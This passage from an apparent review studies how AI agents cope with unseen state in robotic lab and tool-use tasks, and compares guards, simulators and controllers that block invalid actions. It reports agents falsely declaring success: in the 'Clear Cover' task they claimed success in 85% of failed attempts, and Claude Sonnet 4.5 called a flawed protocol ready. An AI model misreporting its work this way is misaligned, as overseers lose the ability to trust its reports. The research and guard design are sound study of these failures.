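| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.3% | 26.7% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 7.5% | 24.2% |

In most of their successful first attempts, the strongest models made at least one mistake and corrected it without help. The researchers designed the obstacles to cause failures, so these rates don't show how often trying first would fail in ordinary work.

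The models did much worse when the failure was hard to see. In a task called *Clear Cover*, the agent has to put two blue cubes into a blue box with a nearly invisible lid. Cubes released above the box land on the lid. Four models made 36 attempts in total and never removed the lid.

In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that the arm kept stopping early on its way down. It concluded that the cube had reached the bottom of the box, released it and later declared the task complete. On *Clear Cover* and a similar task, agents claimed success in 85% of their failed attempts.

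The researchers then took failed attempts from eight tasks with hidden geometry or physics and gave new agents different amounts of information about what had gone wrong:

| Information about the failed attempt | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| It failed | 43% | 29% |
| The size of the error as well | 53% | 50% |
| The hidden cause as well | 93% | 71% |
| A working solution as well | 83% | 86% |

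Naming the cause made a large difference, which suggests that these models could often make the repair but couldn't work out what was wrong. In *Clear Cover*, the cause is a fact about the initial state, like "lid: closed". The message also explained that the cubes were stopping on the lid, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the fact from that of the rule. The percentages come from only 14 or 15 failed attempts per model, each repeated twice.

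Unnoticed failures make checking worthwhile more often because they increase L. Suppose the loss from a failed loading is 2 if the agent notices it, but 50 if the agent carries on and produces a false result. If the agent misses one failure in ten, the average loss per failure is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 50 = 6.8. With p = 0.2, the expected loss from trying is 0.2 × 6.8 = 1.36, so a check with a loss of 1 is worthwhile. If the agent noticed every failure, the expected loss from trying would be only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the same check would not be worthwhile.

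A small test can make such failures easier to recognize. When Xie and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 about the clear lid, it lowered its empty gripper over the box. It detected that the gripper had stopped about 2 cm too high and pushed the lid off before placing the cubes.

They also wrote a general prompt instructing the agent to make one or two small, reversible tests before any action it can't easily undo, and to investigate whenever a movement stops short. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the prompt raised success within three attempts from 75.0% to 90.0%, but first-attempt success rose only from 47.5% to 52.5%. The prompt also included instructions to recheck completed steps and change approach after a failure, so the small tests may account for only part of the improvement.

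## Can the tools or the surrounding software catch the mistake?

A *guard* is a check outside the model that refuses an action whose preconditions don't hold. For the heating device, it could be a few lines of code with access to the lid sensor. If the lid is closed and the agent starts by loading, the guard works like this:

1. The agent proposes `load_vial()`, and the harness sends the proposal to the guard before anything moves.
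2. The guard reads the lid sensor, which returns "closed".
3. It looks up the preconditions of `load_vial()`, which include an open lid.
4. The reading and the precondition don't match, so the guard never sends the command to the device.
5. It returns a reason to the agent: "lid is closed; call open_lid first".

The agent then opens the lid and proposes loading again, and the guard allows the call. The agent made the same wrong assumption as before, but this time it wasted only one call.

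Checking a call's format is not enough. `load_vial()` takes no arguments, so it would pass a format check whether the lid is open or closed. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guard for agents that change orders or issue refunds, distinguishes whether a call is well-formed from whether it is allowed now, because only the second depends on the current state.

### What a refusal should tell the agent

Like any error message, a refusal is more useful if it names the missing fact. It can also name the remedy:

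| Reply | What it adds | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| "error 14" | Something went wrong | Look up the code, inspect the device, try again or give up |
| "lid is closed" | The missing fact | Work out that it should open the lid |
| "lid is closed; call open_lid first" | The missing fact and the remedy | Call `open_lid()` |

The agent also can't tell from "Error 14" whether the arm moved before the failure, so it can't be sure where the vial is. A guard that blocks a call before it is sent can add "command not sent" to the error message, which shows that the call didn't move the arm.

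The best figures on specific refusals come from programming. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found 9,595 calls that relied on something false about the environment, such as a file that didn't exist. These made up about 8% of all calls and occurred in 44% of the runs. When agents recovered, they typically needed three more steps. In 30% of the traced cases, the agent never retried the command.

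One guard identifies what a proposed call assumes, checks each assumption without changing anything, and reports the false one. With these warnings, agents corrected 95% of the bad calls in a controlled test. On 79 live tasks, the guard cut running time by 15.8%, but agents didn't solve more tasks. That makes sense for code, where a call to a missing file usually returns an error and does no harm, so catching it early mainly saves time. The study didn't compare specific warnings with vague ones, so it doesn't show how much naming the false assumption helped.

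*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a refusal should also name a valid next step, because an agent told only that a call is blocked may keep repeating it. The paper's guard enforces written procedures, such as a company rule that staff must check the distance before booking a trip. If the agent tries to book first, the guard blocks the booking and names the distance check as the next step.

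It also blocks calls that are possible now but would prevent the agent from finishing the task within the rules, and it stops the agent from declaring the task done while a required step is missing. A similar rule on the heating device could prevent an agent from reporting success while the vial is still cold.

### Simulating a protocol before running it

A simulation runs the whole plan on a virtual copy of the equipment, so it can show in advance that the tenth step will fail, which a guard that checks one call at a time can't do.

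*PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Argonne National Laboratory, had six language models turn a written procedure for PCR, a method of copying DNA, into commands for laboratory robots. A robotic arm had to move a plate of samples into a thermocycler, which heats and cools the samples, and later into a plate reader, which measures them. Both devices have lids. The models were told in the prompt that each device "must be 'open' before a plate can be placed in" it, but not whether the lids started open or closed.

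Five of the six models didn't open either lid before moving the plate in. In Claude Sonnet 4.5's protocol, the arm puts the plate into the thermocycler, and the lid opens and closes only afterward. Only GPT-5 put all 18 steps in the right order.

This is close to the failure at the heating device, but a missing fact only partly explains it. When they ordered the steps, the models also failed to apply a rule they had. Opening each lid first would have worked whether the lid started open or closed.

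Hsu and colleagues then ran each protocol in the simulation. When the virtual arm pushed a plate into a closed thermocycler, the software detected the collision, stopped the run and described the problem in English. The harness added this message to the model's conversation, and the model revised its protocol. This continued until a run finished without errors:

| Model | Simulation runs needed | Response to the error messages |
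|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | No errors to correct |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | Fixed the same mistake everywhere at once |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | Fixed only the instance in each message |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | Misdiagnosed the first error and added new ones |

Flash-Lite's final protocol still left the seal on the plate during the reading, which would have spoiled the measurement. The simulation tested for collisions and missing objects, not for seals, so it didn't catch the mistake. A researcher had to point out the missing step.

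The researchers also tested whether a model could find such mistakes without the simulation. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a harder plan, which ended with two plates in the same plate reader, and repeatedly asked it to review its protocol. It found and fixed that conflict, then declared the protocol ready, even though it still moved plates into closed devices. In the formal-semantics study, a reviewer without access to the state also did not reduce impossible actions.

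These results come from one initial protocol per model, and the models date from 2025. In a second experiment with fewer kinds of robot, every model's first protocol ran without errors. The researchers also ran a PCR protocol from PRISM on the real equipment and got results similar to those of a scientist working by hand.

### Starting the simulation from the live state

A protocol can pass in simulation but fail in the laboratory if the two start from different states. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Google system called VERID that addresses this problem by keeping a running record of the laboratory bench, including the volume in each well, the supply of pipette tips and any lids on the plates.

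When an agent proposes a block of commands, VERID copies the current record and runs the commands on the copy. The simulation can reject a block that would pipette into a plate with its lid on, draw from an empty well or overfill a container. VERID repeats the check against the live record just before it sends the commands to the equipment.

In one case, an agent running a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon tried to lower eight pipette tips into a trough of dye. The tips span at least 72.0 mm, but the trough is 71.2 mm long, so the simulator rejected the move. The agent immediately revised its plan so that it would mix the dye with seven tips and take samples with four at a time.

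The new plan passed the simulation but produced bad data. Mixing had left a film of dye inside the seven tips, and this film later washed into the samples, adding about 41% more dye than intended. The eighth tip had stayed dry, so its samples were correct but looked too weak by comparison. VERID's simulator missed the problem because it tracked volumes and dimensions, not films of liquid. The agent found the cause by repeating the procedure with a different tip left dry, which moved the apparent fault to that tip.

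The paper consists of three case studies with dyes and water. None includes a comparison with the simulation switched off, so they show that the check can catch errors but not how often it does.

### A controller that forces corrections

An agent with a checking tool may not use it. *BioProAgent* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a finite-state controller that controls when checks happen. Its states are stages of work, such as designing, verifying and correcting, whereas SciBORG's automaton tracks the condition of an instrument.

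The model drafts an experiment, and a second prompt is used to review the science. The model then writes commands for the equipment, and ordinary software checks them against a registry of rules for 22 instruments. If a command breaks a serious rule, the controller moves the agent to the correction stage, and the commands can't run until they pass the check. In one example, the agent sealed a plate and then tried to add a reagent. The software returned an error because it could not add a reagent to a sealed container, and the agent swapped the two steps.

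The headline result is a "physical compliance" of 95.6%, compared with 21.0% for ReAct, a standard design in which a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. Both used Gemini-3-Flash and had the same tools, including the rule checker. The score for each set of commands is

max(0, 1 − 0.2 · *H* − 0.05 · *W*)

where *H* is the number of serious violations and *W* the number of warnings. One serious violation gives 80%, and five give zero. The 95.6% is therefore an average score across 41 tasks, not the share of tasks that were safe.

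The comparison with ReAct also makes the guard look more important than it was:

| System, all with Gemini-3-Flash | Physical compliance | Accuracy of the settings |
|---|---|---|
| Model prompted directly, with no agent loop | 99.6% | 28.7% |
| ReAct | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| AutoGPT | 91.1% | 46.8% |
| BioProAgent without its checks | 90.2% | not reported |
| BioProAgent | 95.6% | 61.0% |

The model broke the fewest rules when it wrote the commands in one go, but according to Liu and colleagues, it did so by writing simple, cautious commands that often had the wrong settings. BioProAgent's advantage was combining high compliance with much better settings. Removing the checks lowered compliance by only 5.4 percentage points, while removing the controller cut it to 4.9%. Most of the gain over ReAct therefore seems to come from the controller's orderly workflow rather than the checks' refusals.

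In another test, the researchers planted faults in 30 sets of commands. BioProAgent corrected 90% of them and ReAct none. They then stopped ReAct from finishing until its commands passed the check, as a strict guard would. It still corrected none and got stuck in a loop every time. The researchers blame the long, faulty command files that filled the model's input. A stronger reasoning model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, corrected 93.3% when prompted directly, so a capable model may not need this controller to make repairs. All the tests ran in simulation.

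### Changing the tools and leaving the agent alone

Guards stop bad calls, but better tools can make bad calls less likely. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) studied 142 failed runs, with 3,656 turns between agent and environment. The tasks involved airline bookings, retail orders, files, customer records and medical records. They located the first wrong step in each run and assigned it to one of six classes.

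They then changed the tools without changing the agent or its model. A command that moves to another folder, for example, now reported the new location and its contents. Other tools reported how many records remained unread, did common calculations, rejected requests that broke a rule, or ran a likely next step automatically. These are the failures of GPT-4.1 on 150 tasks, added up across the five settings:

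| Class of failure | Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-space navigation | Reads only part of a patient's record | 13 | 2 |
| State awareness | Is wrong about the current folder | 3 | 1 |
| Tool output processing | Picks the wrong item from a list of prices | 14 | 6 |
| Domain rule violation | Changes a booking that can't be changed | 4 | 4 |
| User instruction following | Writes the wrong content in a file | 7 | 11 |
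| Resource exhaustion | Runs out of turns or text | 12 | 8 |

An agent that has never learned the lid's position fits best under state-space navigation, which fell the most. State awareness covers agents that lose track of where they are. The equivalent change for the heating device would be to end every tool's reply with a line such as "lid: closed, vial: outside". The agent would see this line only after its first call, which would be too late to help with the initial state unless that call was harmless.

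Rule violations didn't fall overall, even though some tools now rejected forbidden requests. This may be because the violations also include cases where an agent wrongly tells a customer that a permitted change is forbidden. The agent never requests the change, so there is no call for the tool to check. For these cases, Song and colleagues added hints to the tools' replies, such as whether a booking can be changed. Some other failures increased because agents that got past one problem then failed at a later one.

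Across three models, average success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5%, depending on the setting. Success rose by 11.8% on the tasks the researchers had studied before designing the changes and by 7.0% on new tasks, so the 7.0% figure is the better guide to how much such changes would help elsewhere.

### Does a guard make a state description unnecessary?

A guard supplies a missing fact when a call depends on it, so the harness doesn't have to predict which facts will matter, and the agent's input stays short. If a refused call has almost no downside, it is reasonable to leave the lid out of the description and let the guard report it.

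But the guard needs the true state as much as the agent does. If it relies on a stale record, it can even cause the failure. Suppose the device has only a single `toggle_lid()`, and someone has opened the lid by hand since the guard's last update:

| Event | Guard's record | Actual lid |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | closed | open |
| The agent proposes `load_vial()`, and the guard refuses | closed | open |
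| The agent follows the guard's advice and calls `toggle_lid()` | open | closed |
| The agent proposes `load_vial()`, and the guard allows it | open | closed |

The agent's first call was correct and would have worked without the guard.

A guard also needs a rule for when it can't establish the state. StateMirror lets uncertain calls through, which is sensible when a mistake wastes a few programming steps. BioProAgent stops if it encounters a risk that isn't in its registry. For a device that can break a vial, refusing the call and requesting a new lid reading would be safer than letting the call through.

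The guard also can't enforce a precondition that nobody wrote down, and no list of preconditions is complete. For this reason, the software missed both the sealed plate in PRISM and the film of dye in VERID. *LEANGUARD* has a mathematical proof that it admits only calls its policy allows, but such a proof can't show that the policy covers everything or that a sensor works.

Even a correct refusal can come too late to be useful. A robot with one gripper might pick up an uncapped vial and then learn that the lid is closed. It can't open the lid while holding the vial, and it may have nowhere to put the vial down. If it had known at the start that the lid was closed, it would have opened the lid first.

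Agents can use VERID's record to plan as well as to check. In the trough experiment, the agent compared the trough's capacity (15.7 mL) with the volume it needed (12 mL). It worked out that there might not be enough room to dilute the dye in place, so it planned to measure the dye's strength first. It made this plan before the simulator had rejected anything.

An agent may retry after a refusal, as ReAct did in every case with the forced check. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes a guard that limits retries. When the agent reaches the limit, the guard permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all earlier feedback.

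Guards are still useful because they can replace damage with an error that the agent can recover from. In the formal-semantics study, the software ended runs after an impossible action. It already had the true state and the rules, so it could have rejected the action and let the agent continue.

How much this weakens the case for checking first depends on how many wrong calls the guard catches. With the same numbers as before (a closed lid in 20% of runs, a loss of 50 for a broken vial and 2 for a clear error), a guard that catches a share *q* of wrong calls reduces the expected loss from trying without looking from 10 to

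0.2 × [2*q* + 50(1 − *q*)]

StateMirror's published accuracy implies that it catches about 72% of wrong calls. A lid guard that did equally well would greatly reduce the expected loss, to about 3.1, but a check that adds 1 to the loss would still be worthwhile. The agent could skip the check only if the guard caught more than about 94% of wrong calls.
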